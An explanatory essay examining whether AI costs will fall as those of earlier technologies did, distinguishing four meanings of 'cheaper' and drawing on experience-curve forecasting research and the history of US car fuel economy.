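# Will AI Get Cheaper and More Efficient, as Earlier Technologies Did?

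## The argument that AI will get cheaper, and four things "cheaper" can mean

Artificial intelligence is expensive to build and run. The companies that offer it fill data centres with specialised chips and pay for the electricity the chips use, and critics doubt that the results justify the money or the power. The usual reply is that the first computers, cars and mobile phones were also expensive and inefficient, that later ones improved, and that AI is now at the same early stage. How good this reply is depends on what happened to those earlier technologies and on what the speaker means by "cheaper", which can refer to at least four different quantities.

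In January 2026, the technology writer John Battelle made the case in *AI Can't Cost This Much (Predictions 2026, #8)* with a thought experiment. Suppose that in 1960 computer industry analysts had correctly forecast today's demand for computing, and had priced it at the cost of the machines they knew. IBM's most sophisticated computers sold for roughly $23 million in today's dollars, and Battelle estimates that each had about one ninety-billionth of the power of a single node in a modern data centre. The analysts' bill would have been many times the output of the whole world economy, because it would have left out Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two, which nobody had made by then. Battelle expects AI to get cheaper in the same way, because there is "too much money to be made" from cheaper methods for companies not to find them, and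 he calls pricing the future at present costs "a losing bet". OpenAI had made spending commitments of more than $1.4 trillion, and he doubts that it will ever spend the money. He admits that his reasoning relies more on "historical rhyming" than on quantitative analysis.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a February 2025 post, *Three Observations*, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months, works out to about 1.6 times a year. He also compared AI to the transistor, which spread into almost every product until people stopped thinking about it. That July he told an audience at the Federal Reserve that the industry was about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *'Intelligence too cheap to meter' is AI's next frontier, Sam Altman says*. The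 phrase comes from a 1954 speech about nuclear power, according to RoboRhythms. Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility* reports that he used it again at an investors' summit in 2026 but conceded that it "didn't quite work" for the energy industry.

Other defenders of the argument cite different technologies. Romero (2025), in *Why the Cost of AI Keeps Magically Going Down*, cites the television, which was once a luxury and is now very cheap. Folarin, in *The Long Arc of Efficiency*, cites the refrigerator. The most useful example is from the University of Michigan engineer Duraisamy (2026), in *Ode to relentless engineering*, because someone wrote down the pessimistic forecast. In 2008 an IBM executive, Dave Turek, estimated that an exascale computer (one that performs a billion billion calculations a second) could need two gigawatts if it used only ordinary processors,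 about the output of a medium-sized nuclear power station. Duraisamy used to show students a picture of the Hoover Dam to make the same point. Today's exascale machines draw around 20 megawatts, a hundredth of Turek's figure. But his estimate applied only to machines built from ordinary processors, and he gave it as a reason to find another design, which engineers then did.

### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

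1. Early versions of a technology are inefficient and expensive.
2. Wide use and competition lead engineers to improve it, so later versions cost less and waste less.
3. Today's AI is an early version.
4. So AI will become cheap and efficient.

Hardly anyone disputes that early machines are wasteful. The argument depends mostly on the claim that use and competition bring costs down, which its defenders explain by pointing out that waste costs owners money. Shim (2025), IBM's sustainability chief, argues in *Why an AI energy crisis may not unfold how you think* that companies paying for oversized models will naturally move to smaller ones and to chips that suit the job. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, blamed the price of chips in a letter to shareholders, noting that most AI so far had run on a single supplier's product, and promised that Amazon's own chips would help, as the trade magazine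 CRN reported in *Andy Jassy*. Both companies have something to sell, but the incentive they describe is real enough.

An incentive to cut costs does not guarantee that anyone can cut them, however, and defenders chose their historical examples because they turned out well. Duraisamy admits to "some sampling bias" and that some promising technologies never scaled. He answers that AI has already improved very fast and that "we're still so early". On the discussion site Lemmy, one commenter wrote that new technology "has always been horribly inefficient" until more people saw it. A poster called GamingChairModel replied with the example of supersonic passenger flight, which worked but stayed expensive and lost to slower, cheaper aircraft.

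It is also unclear how early in its development today's AI is. Chatbots are new, but they run on chips that the industry has been refining for some sixty years, so part of the early, easy improvement may have happened before the first chatbot appeared.

Someone who accepts every premise of this argument still has to ask what will become cheaper. Georgia Ray, a data scientist at The Chancery Lane Project, a legal non-profit that promotes climate clauses in contracts, ran into this problem in *Artificial intelligence and energy usage* (2025). Ray wrote it that February, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that was said to match its rivals' accuracy with fewer chips and less energy. Ray recalled a 1999 article, headlined "Dig more coal — the PCs are coming", which predicted that the internet would soon use half of the American electricity supply. In 2024 data centres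 used about 4%. Ray argued that the journalists of 1999 had gone wrong by projecting growth in a straight line from the technology's first form, and that AI was always going to "slim down" because that was "economically sensible".

A year later Ray withdrew the forecast. *Beyond legal* (Ray, 2026) reports that electricity use had risen along with efficiency, because the savings lowered prices and lower prices led to enough extra use to outweigh the savings. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. DeepSeek had also saved less energy than it first appeared to, since its low-energy training had depended on the energy-intensive training of earlier models, and the finished model needed more energy each time somebody used it.

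Ray's evidence shows that shipments of AI chips rose while the chips and the software improved, but not how much of the growth came from lower prices, because people might have bought more chips anyway as models became more useful. Ray gave up the claim that greater efficiency would reduce total energy use, but not the prediction that engineers would find ways to do the same work with less. By April 2026, a second *Beyond legal* post from the Chancery Lane Project took the extra demand as given and concentrated on contract terms that influence where the electricity comes from.

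### Tokens, training and inference

AI here mostly means large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. These models read and write text in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word page takes about 400 tokens. Providers usually charge by the token, with different rates for the text a customer sends and the text the model produces. Altman told the 2026 summit that OpenAI's business would look fundamentally like "selling tokens".

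*Training* builds a model by exposing it to very large amounts of data. *Inference* runs the finished model to answer a request. A developer pays for training once or at intervals, but the cost of inference recurs with every use. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* notes that a single query typically costs little, but one model may receive billions a day.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. For example, GPQA-Diamond consists of hard science questions, and SWE-bench Verified consists of software engineering tasks. Because the questions stay the same, researchers can tell whether two models from different years are equally good, at least on that test.

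Developers train a *reasoning model* to write out long intermediate working before it answers. The International AI Safety Report, in an extract on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2026), credits this use of extra computing power with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Every major general-purpose model now goes through this kind of training, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. This matters for cost because the working also consists of tokens, which someone has to pay for.

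### Four quantities

The poster who brought up supersonic flight had started the thread by asking which cost was supposed to be falling: the cost of running one particular model, of doing a task to a particular standard, or of running the newest flagship. GamingChairModel suspected that people online talked past one another because the answers differed. The total bill, which the poster left out, is a fourth quantity, and each of the four has a rough counterpart in driving.

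| Quantity | What it measures | Counterpart in cars |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token | What a provider charges for a unit of text from a given model | The price of a gallon of fuel |
| Price at fixed performance | The lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score | The fuel used per mile by a car of unchanged weight and power |
| Frontier cost | What it costs to run the best-scoring model of the day on a task | The fuel used per mile by the cars people buy |
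| Total use | All the money spent on AI, or all the electricity it consumes, summed over users | All the fuel burned |

The comparison with a car's fuel use is imperfect. Fuel per mile is a volume, while price at fixed performance is an amount of money that already includes the price of tokens. Few drivers buy the most powerful car on sale, whereas many people who use AI choose the best available model or something close to it. The comparison also covers only running costs and leaves out the cost of designing the car, which corresponds to training the model.

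**Price per token** is the easiest figure to look up, and on its own it says little about what a piece of work costs. *Token Arena* (2026), a proposal for measuring the cost and energy use of AI services, supplies the missing terms:

cost per correct answer = (price per token × tokens used per question) ÷ share of answers that are correct

A hypothetical model that is priced at $2 per million tokens, uses 1,000 tokens per question and answers half the questions correctly costs 0.4 cents per correct answer. If its successor is priced at $1 per million tokens, uses 8,000 tokens per question and answers 80% correctly, each correct answer costs one cent. The price per token has halved, but a correct answer costs two and a half times as much. A model with a higher price per token can also cost less per correct answer if it uses enough fewer tokens.

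**Price at fixed performance** is what it costs to reach a given benchmark score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, track it over time by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged. A new, expensive model cannot raise this figure, because buyers content with the old score can keep using the old model. The figure can rise only if a provider withdraws a cheap model or raises its price. Gundlach and colleagues saw some increases, mostly after low-cost platforms dropped old models, and excluded them as unrepresentative. The argument from history is therefore safest for this meaning of "cheaper", almost by construction, and measured prices of this kind have fallen quickly. However, buyers get the benefit only if they stay at the same level of performance.

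**Frontier cost** can rise or fall whenever a new model takes the top score, because the new leader may cost more or less to run than the last one. Gundlach and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the price of inference falls tenfold, but the next one per cent of performance takes a hundred times as much inference, so running the best model costs ten times as much as before. Electricity use in supercomputers has followed a similar pattern. The American supercomputer Jaguar drew 7 megawatts in 2008, and today's exascale machines draw nearly three times that, despite the engineering that Duraisamy admires. Altman's post also points towards rising costs at the top. The first of its three observations is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the resources required. Romero opens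 the case for cheap AI by apologising for its timing, because news had just leaked that OpenAI was planning subscriptions far more expensive than any it then sold.

**Total use** depends on all of this and on how much people do with AI. Ray gives the example of a driver who buys a car that costs half as much to run, starts making weekend trips by car instead of by train, and ends up burning more fuel than before. The fuel bill rises only if the driver more than doubles the old mileage. By Shim's figures, data centres' computing power grew by 500% between 2010 and 2018, but their energy use rose by only 6% because efficiency improved almost as fast. Folarin cites much the same record but still warns that efficiency "doesn't erase demand". Altman expects demand to outpace efficiency. He predicts in his post that lower prices will lead to much more use, and he sees no reason for exponentially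 growing investment to stop soon.

All four can therefore change differently over the same few years. Petrol might become more expensive while engineers improve the engine. Buyers might use that improvement to drive heavier cars, and the nation's fuel consumption would then depend on how far people drove.

Both leading statements of the argument switch between these quantities. Altman's claim concerns price at fixed performance, but his evidence is the price per token, which he says fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. A tenfold yearly decline would come to roughly twentyfold over that period, so the two figures cannot be measuring the same thing. Battelle starts from the cost of a unit of computing and ends by questioning total spending. The analysts in the thought experiment know the demand in advance, so only the price can change. Actual buyers respond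 to the price, and much of today's demand for computing exists because computing became so cheap.

The price of AI and the electricity it uses also don't always fall together. A provider that cuts its prices to keep up with a competitor makes AI cheaper for the customer without saving any power.

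## How the future cost of a technology is forecast from its past

One rule that forecasters use is the *generalized Moore's law*, under which a technology's unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Sam Altman's claim that AI gets ten times cheaper every year fits this rule. Another is *Wright's law*, which many economists call the experience curve. Under this rule, unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (every unit made so far) doubles, which fits the idea that wide use brings costs down. Researchers have tested both rules on the cost records of several dozen technologies, so there is evidence on how accurate such forecasts are and how quickly they become less accurate as they reach further ahead.

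### The two rules

The generalized Moore's law extends the observation about computer chips to the cost of anything:

cost after t years = initial cost × e^(μt)

Here e is the constant 2.718 and μ (the Greek letter mu) is the rate of change, which is negative when costs fall. A small μ nearly equals the yearly percentage change, so −0.10 means a fall of about 10% a year. Altman's tenfold yearly fall would be a μ of −2.3.

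Theodore Wright published his rule in 1936, after studying how the cost of an aeroplane changed as a factory built more of them:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−w), known as the *learning rate*.

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two rules coincide if cumulative production grows by a constant percentage a year. Cumulative production then doubles at regular intervals, so a constant percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a constant percentage fall per year. If cumulative production grows in proportion to e^(rt), then w = −μ/r.

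Suppose a product's cost falls 10% a year while its cumulative production grows 40% a year. Then μ is the natural logarithm of 0.9, or −0.105, and r is the natural logarithm of 1.4, or 0.336. Dividing −μ by r gives a w of about 0.31, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 20%. As a rough check, cumulative production doubles in just over two years, and two successive 10% cuts reduce the cost by 19%.

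How fast a technology gets cheaper depends on how fast its cumulative production grows as well as on its learning rate. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated both rules for 51 technologies. They put the learning rate of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent, at 69% and that of hard disk drives at 47%. But the solvent's cost fell only about 4% a year, against about 45% for the drives, because its cumulative production would have taken some thirty years to double, while that of the drives doubled in little more than one. The solvent's learning rate is also uncertain, because when production grows slowly, the estimate depends heavily on a guess about how much was made before the records began.

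### Testing the rules on the past

Nobody can check a forecast made today until years have passed, so researchers test forecasting methods by *hindcasting*. They pick a date in the past, fit a rule to the data available by then, forecast the following years, and compare the result with what happened. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the complete record, because a flexible enough formula can fit almost any past data.

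In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six laws by using each to predict the past costs of 62 technologies from earlier data. The records covered between 10 and 39 years. The six were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, Goddard's law, and two combinations, Wright's with Moore's and Wright's with Goddard's. In Goddard's law, cost depends on how much the industry makes each year, so all progress comes from economies of scale.

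Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Goddard's law did worse than the others over short horizons, which suggests that past production matters as well as the current scale of output. The combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. With only a decade or two of data, an extra parameter mostly fits noise.

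Forecast errors grew with the number of years ahead. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio between the forecast and the actual cost, so that a forecast of double the actual cost counts the same as one of half. The square root of this error rose in a straight line, by about 0.025 for each year ahead. For example, using data on household solar power up to 2009, they forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range was four times the bottom for 2020 but more than 25 times for 2030.

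Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. The sample wasn't random, because Nagy and colleagues took every record they could find that was long enough, and people tend to compile such records for products whose costs have changed in an interesting way. Lafond and colleagues, who drew on the same database, warn that it probably has a strong sample bias.

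### How far ahead a trend holds

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wanted to give planners the probability of different future prices as well as the expected price. The traditional method is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and extend it, which assumes that the cost returns to the line after an unusually bad year. Farmer and Lafond instead treated cost as a *random walk with drift*, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost.

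"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" starts with 66 technologies and keeps the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, it makes forecasts from every possible past date by averaging the previous five yearly changes in cost and projecting that trend forward from the latest cost. This gives 8,212 forecasts, of which the paper mainly uses the 6,391 that reach no more than twenty years ahead. The five-year window is very short so that the paper can run as many tests as possible.

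In its simplest form, their formula for the error is:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ (tau) is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from future shocks, which add up year after year even if the forecaster knows the trend perfectly. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend. An average of m noisy yearly changes misses the true trend by around K/√m. The forecaster repeats that error every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large, and its square is K²τ²/m.

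| Years ahead (τ) | τ + τ²/m, trend from 5 yearly changes | τ + τ²/m, trend from 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 20 | 100 | 40 |

For a technology with a K of 0.1, a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes would typically miss by a factor of about 1.7. The two sources of error are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, the error in the estimated trend is larger, which is a problem for technologies with short price histories, including AI.

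The actual squared errors were about twice what this formula gives, because good years tended to follow good years and bad years tended to follow bad years. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and set it to the value that best matched the errors, which partly explains why the adjusted formula gets their overall size right. Its match to how the errors grow with the forecast horizon is more impressive, since a single parameter had to work at all twenty horizons. Using more of the past also improved the forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. Older data would have made the forecasts worse if trends often broke.

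Beyond about eleven years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this. Farmer and Lafond picked their 53 improving technologies by looking at the complete records. A forecaster in the past would not have known which technologies would qualify, so the odds apply only to a technology whose cost is already known to be falling.

Technologies that improve faster are also harder to predict. Across the 53, K, the size of the yearly shocks, rose with the rate of improvement, and a straight line accounted for 87% of the variation. Neoprene rubber got about 2% cheaper a year, with yearly shocks of about the same size. DNA sequencing, the fastest improver, had a μ of −0.84 and a K of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern in advance. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between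 risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. Because the trend grows along with the shocks, the extra uncertainty mostly affects how far the cost will fall, and has much less effect on whether it will fall. Solar modules, with a μ of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, had large shocks for their rate of improvement, but from 33 years of data Farmer and Lafond still put the chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at only about 5%.

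### Forecasts and outcomes since 2020

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared Moore's and Wright's laws with human judgement in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. For six energy technologies, they took cost predictions that researchers had earlier collected from experts, used the two laws to make forecasts from the same period, and compared both with the costs observed in 2019. The forecasts made with the laws were closer than the experts' and had ranges more likely to contain the actual cost. But both sets of forecasts underestimated progress in almost every technology.

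Past forecasts greatly underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, from the models that inform international climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Many of the models included a *floor cost*, the lowest cost the modellers assumed solar could ever reach, and prices repeatedly fell below it. When Way and colleagues used Wright's law to forecast solar, wind and battery costs from past data, most later costs fell inside the 95% range. However, these tests used the actual figures for later production, which a real forecast would have to estimate. Forecasts for electrolysers, which use electricity to make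 hydrogen, were worse because the record was short and erratic.

These tests cover technologies that did well. Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant, so an analyst has to decide whether a technology is improving before using these methods.

The newest application is to space launches, where the record is long enough to include a stall in the fall of costs. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) used data on more than 4,400 launches and found that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to about $3,900 in 2025, in 2024 dollars. This is a fall of 21.2% for each doubling of the total payload launched. Wright's law fitted somewhat better than Moore's, accounting for 79% of the variation against 74%. When they forecast from 2015, actual costs stayed within the margin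 of error of their best forecast until 2023. They think the method is more likely to underestimate future falls than to overestimate them.

The same record suggests caution about the constant rate that both rules assume. After the Apollo programme ended, launch costs rose slightly and then stayed broadly flat until the early 1990s, so a forecaster in 1990 with fifteen years of data would have seen almost no progress. Terzi and Nicoli estimate that costs fell 17% per doubling during the Cold War and 44% afterwards. Within a single family of rockets, costs fell only about 6% per doubling. Over the past three decades, most of the fall in average cost came from customers moving their payloads to cheaper rockets, rather than from manufacturers getting better at building existing ones.

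### Time or production

The two rules give different reasons why costs fall. In Moore's version, costs depend only on time and fall whether or not anyone buys the product. In Wright's version, costs fall because of production, as workers and managers learn by making things and sales pay for research and better factories. Governments have relied on Wright's version when they subsidise a young industry to push it "down its learning curve", and so does the premise that AI will improve because so many people use it.

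Price data can't easily show whether Wright's law or Moore's law is right. In their hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues supplied Wright's law with the actual later production figures, which no real forecaster would have. It still did only slightly better than Moore's law, which used only past costs. They explain that cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out the ups and downs in production. If production grows by an average of about 10% a year, the growth of cumulative production varies only about 22% as much as the growth of production itself. Cumulative production therefore rises almost exponentially with time, so the two laws give similar forecasts.

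Matt Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, argues that a steady fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production is not "particularly strong evidence for learning curves". The chart would look much the same whether progress came entirely from learning, entirely from other causes or from any mix of the two.

Lower prices also lead people to buy more, so falling costs can cause production to grow. A model by the economist William Nordhaus lets us calculate how misleading this can be. Suppose costs fall 5% a year for reasons unrelated to production, such as better materials from another industry. Demand grows 10% a year on its own, plus 1% for every 1% fall in price, so production grows about 15% a year. Plotting cost against cumulative production then gives a w of one third and a learning rate of 21%, although none of the fall in cost came from experience making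 the product.

To separate the causes, researchers need a case in which production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to price. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what the war required. An official review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders later levelled off and fell, so cumulative production no longer grew in step with time. Ford, for example, began building one type of armoured car in May 1943 and was making 400 a month by September. Output dropped steeply the following spring, but labour hours per vehicle kept falling, as expected if experience matters more than the current rate of output.

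A study of American military production in the Second World War attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a general trend over time. It used labour records for 152 types of aircraft, ships and vehicles, unit costs for 523 products, and price indices for whole branches of the War Department. The study is the best evidence that making more of something makes it cheaper, but it also implies that about half of the fall would have happened anyway. The result is an average over very different products, some of which hardly responded to experience. Mishina's earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant found that productivity stopped rising when production was cut back, the opposite of what happened at Ford.

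"Experience" may also stand in for something else. In the war data it could mean what workers learned on the job, or research and investment that grew alongside output. In *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects*, Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025) found that they could explain the costs of power-generation technologies better by separating the effect of larger plants from the effect of learning than by using a single learning rate. Funk and Magee have also documented large improvements in technologies before anyone produced them commercially, so some progress doesn't depend on sales.

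### When output stops growing

The choice of rule hardly affects a forecast as long as production grows exponentially. But no product's sales grow exponentially forever. Successful technologies tend to follow an S-curve, in which production grows exponentially for a long time, often decades, and then levels off as the market fills up.

In the earlier example, cost was falling 10% a year while cumulative production grew 40% a year. If yearly output now stays at its latest level, the next three doublings of cumulative production will take three and a half, seven and fourteen years, instead of about two years each. After ten years, cost will have fallen by 65% under Moore's law but only about 34% under Wright's law. If production stopped altogether, cost would stop falling under Wright's law but keep falling 10% a year under Moore's.

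The wartime result suggests that the truth often lies between the two. A forecast based on Wright's law therefore also needs a forecast of how much people will buy. Predicting those purchases is a large part of forecasting the cost of a technology such as AI, whose growth depends on companies continuing to spend heavily.

Supplementary data from *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, a study by Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues, are consistent with a slowdown of this kind. They divided the growth of technologies into formative, accelerating and steady phases, and compared the same technology across phases. Between the accelerating and steady phases, the fall in cost per doubling got larger in 10 of 17 cases, but the fall per year got larger in only 6 of 19. The samples are small, and most of the cases come from individual countries, where costs depend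 partly on production elsewhere.

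## Cars: efficiency gains that went into weight and power

Cars are a common example in the argument that AI will get cheaper as earlier technologies did, and the early years of the Ford Model T fit it well. Ford launched the car in 1908 at $850, several hundred dollars more than its Model N, and sold 10,607 in the first year, according to Freethink's *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T*. By 1924 the price had fallen to $260, according to Human Progress, a website that argues for free markets. *Cost and Production of Ford Vehicles, 1908-1924*, a page on a transport geography site, lists prices of $950 and $300 instead, and 1924 output of 2 million cars. By either set of figures, the price fell by more than two thirds in sixteen years.

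Model T prices followed Wright's law between 1908 and 1927, according to an analysis recalled by Baudin (2011). Ford built 16.5 million Model Ts in all, so cumulative production doubled fewer than eleven times after the first year, and the drop from $850 to $260 was at least 10% per doubling. Other prices rose over those years, so the decline per doubling was steeper after adjusting for inflation.

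After the Model T, the price of a basic car fell much more slowly. Human Progress calculates that an American blue-collar worker had to work about 510 hours to buy a Model T in 1924 and has to work 446 hours to buy a Nissan Versa today, a fall of 12.5% in a century. Modern cars are also faster, safer, more comfortable and more reliable, as Human Progress notes, so most of what manufacturers learned after 1924 went into making cars better rather than reducing the hours of work needed to buy one.

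### Were early cars the least efficient?

The argument also holds that early versions waste energy. For cars, the longest record comes from the University of Michigan. Sivak and Tsimhoni (2009), in *Fuel efficiency of vehicles on US roads*, divided the distance American vehicles covered each year by the fuel they burned, starting in 1923. Sivak and Schoettle (2017), in *On-Road Fuel Economy of Vehicles in the United States*, extended the series to 2015. The average vehicle travelled 14.0 miles per gallon (mpg) in 1923 and about the same in 1935. Fuel economy then slowly fell to its lowest point, 11.9 mpg, in 1973, the year of the first oil embargo.

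Average fuel economy was at its lowest on record in 1973, after half a century of development. The average includes trucks and buses, and trucks probably burned more fuel per mile as they grew and carried heavier loads. But the average for cars alone also fell, from 15.3 mpg in 1936 to 13.4 in 1973. The series begins fifteen years after the Model T's launch, so the first cars may have been less efficient than any year's average in it.

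Sivak and Schoettle think engines improved between 1935 and 1973, but that manufacturers worked on power and acceleration instead of fuel economy. This is their judgement about the cause, since their data contain only distances and fuel. The evidence is better for the years after 1975, because the government began to record the weight and power of new vehicles as well as their fuel use.

### New vehicles since 1975

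The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has data on every model of car and light truck (pickups, vans and most sport utility vehicles, or SUVs) sold in the country since the 1975 model year. According to its *Automotive Trends Report* (EPA, 2026), the average new vehicle got 13.1 miles per gallon (mpg) in 1975 and a record 27.2 mpg in 2024. Fuel use per mile roughly halved over those 49 years, falling about 1.5% a year. The price of solar modules, by comparison, fell about 10% a year over several decades.

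Almost none of the improvement came at a steady 1.5%. Fuel economy, weight and power moved together in three different ways:

| Model year | Miles per gallon | Weight (pounds) | Horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 13.1 | 4,060 | 137 |
| 1981 | 20.5 | about 3,200 | 102 |
| 2004 | 19.3 | 4,111 | about 210 |
| 2024 | 27.2 | 4,354 | 258 |

From 1975 to the early 1980s, fuel economy rose sharply while the average vehicle lost a fifth of its weight and a quarter of its power. Much of the fuel saving came from people buying lighter, less powerful vehicles. Between 1979 and 1980 alone, average fuel economy rose from 15.9 to 19.2 mpg as four- and six-cylinder engines displaced the eight-cylinder engines that had dominated the market. Fuel economy continued to rise slowly, reaching 22.0 mpg in 1987, although weight and power had already begun to increase again.

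Fuel economy then fell for seventeen years. The average new vehicle in 2004 got 19.3 mpg, less than in 1981, but it had twice the horsepower and weighed 28% more. Since 2004 all three have generally risen together, with fuel economy up 41%, horsepower up 23% and weight up 6%. The average new vehicle now reaches 60 miles an hour in 7.5 seconds, compared with 15.6 in 1980.

Buyers also moved from sedans and station wagons to SUVs. Sedans and wagons fell from more than 80% of production in 1975 to less than 25% in 2024, when SUVs made up 60%. Every type became much more efficient over that period. Sedans and wagons went from 13.5 to 33.5 mpg, and pickups, which improved least, went from 11.9 to 20.5. With the 1975 mix of types and each type's 2024 fuel economy, the 2024 average would have been about 30 mpg instead of 27.2.

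Progress looks much faster when the EPA divides fuel use per mile by horsepower. That ratio has fallen by over 70% for gasoline vehicles since 1975. But drivers rarely use an engine's full power, and a manufacturer can lower the ratio by adding horsepower without saving any fuel.

### Electric and hybrid cars

More than half of the gain in new vehicles' average fuel economy between 2019 and 2024 came from plug-in vehicles, meaning battery-electric cars and hybrids that can run on electricity from a charger. These made up almost 10% of new vehicles in 2024. The average rose from 24.9 to 27.2 mpg with plug-in vehicles included, but only from 24.6 to 25.6 mpg without them (EPA, 2026). Seven large manufacturers whose averages improved over those years would have recorded a decline if the EPA had left out their plug-ins.

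The 25.6 figure still includes ordinary hybrids, which charge their batteries from the engine and the brakes. "Strong" hybrids, which can briefly drive on the battery alone, were 9.5% of production in 2024 and averaged 35.5 mpg. Excluding them too leaves an average of about 24.7 mpg, the same as for all new vehicles in 2016. Engineers kept improving conventional engines in those eight years, but the average conventional vehicle sold used about as much fuel as before.

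The EPA rates an electric car's fuel economy by the miles it travels on as much electrical energy as a gallon of gasoline contains. Battery-electric cars averaged about 100 mpg on this measure in 2024. The measure leaves out the energy lost in generating the electricity, and that loss can be large.

### What Knittel measured

The EPA's averages combine what engineers learned to do with what buyers wanted done. Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, tried to separate them. Christopher Knittel, an economist at MIT, collected data on nearly every passenger car and light truck sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006, about 27,000 entries in all, and fitted an equation of this form:

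log(mpg) = T + a × log(weight) + b × log(horsepower) + c × log(torque) + other features

Torque is an engine's turning force and matters most for towing. The "other features" include whether the vehicle has a manual gearbox or a diesel engine. The numbers a, b and c measure the trade-off a manufacturer faces, and Knittel estimated them by comparing heavy vehicles with light ones and strong vehicles with weak ones. T has a separate value for each year. Knittel measures technical progress by the rise in T since 1980, which shows how much farther a vehicle of the same weight and power could go on a gallon.

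For passenger cars, a 10% cut in weight was associated with 4.2% more miles per gallon, and a 10% cut in horsepower with 2.6% more. Torque made little difference. For light trucks, torque mattered more than horsepower. A 10% cut in torque was associated with about 3% more miles per gallon, and a 10% cut in weight with 3.6% more.

Knittel found that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% between 1980 and 2006 if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels. It actually rose about 15%. MIT News' *The case of the missing gas mileage* reports that the average vehicle gained 26% in weight and 107% in horsepower over that period, and that average fuel economy was around 27 mpg when it could have been around 37.

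The added weight and power roughly account for the gap. By Knittel's estimates for passenger cars, 26% more weight lowers fuel economy by about 9%, and 107% more horsepower lowers it by about 17%. Together they leave about 75% of the fuel economy a car would otherwise have, which reduces a 60% improvement to a gain of about 20% (1.6 × 0.75 = 1.2). Extra torque and the shift from cars to light trucks, which rose from about 20% of sales in 1980 to 51% in 2004, can explain some of the remaining difference.

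Of the four quantities, the 60% figure corresponds to price at fixed performance. With 2006 technology, a car with the size and power of a 1980 model could have burned about 37% less fuel per mile. The 15% figure is closer to frontier cost because it describes the cars people actually bought, which burned only about 13% less fuel per mile. Both figures are correct, so anyone who cites cars as proof that technology becomes efficient has to choose between them. Buyers also got quicker and larger vehicles for their fuel.

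Knittel's estimate could be too high if manufacturers spent more over time on each car's fuel-saving parts, because the equation would count the extra spending as progress. Knittel added vehicle prices as a stand-in for this spending, and the estimated progress hardly changed. Two other statistical methods gave gains for passenger cars of between about 53% and 86%. An earlier study by Nicholas Lutsey and Daniel Sperling found a potential gain of 12% between 1987 and 2004, compared with the 22% that Knittel's results imply. Knittel suspects that they measured engine efficiency and drag too crudely, which would lower their estimate.

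The 15% is also uncertain. Knittel used unadjusted laboratory results, whereas the EPA estimates fuel economy in everyday driving and has changed its method as driving habits and vehicles changed. In the EPA's series, the average rose only about 5%, from 19.2 mpg in 1980 to 20.1 in 2006, which makes the gap between possible and actual fuel economy larger.

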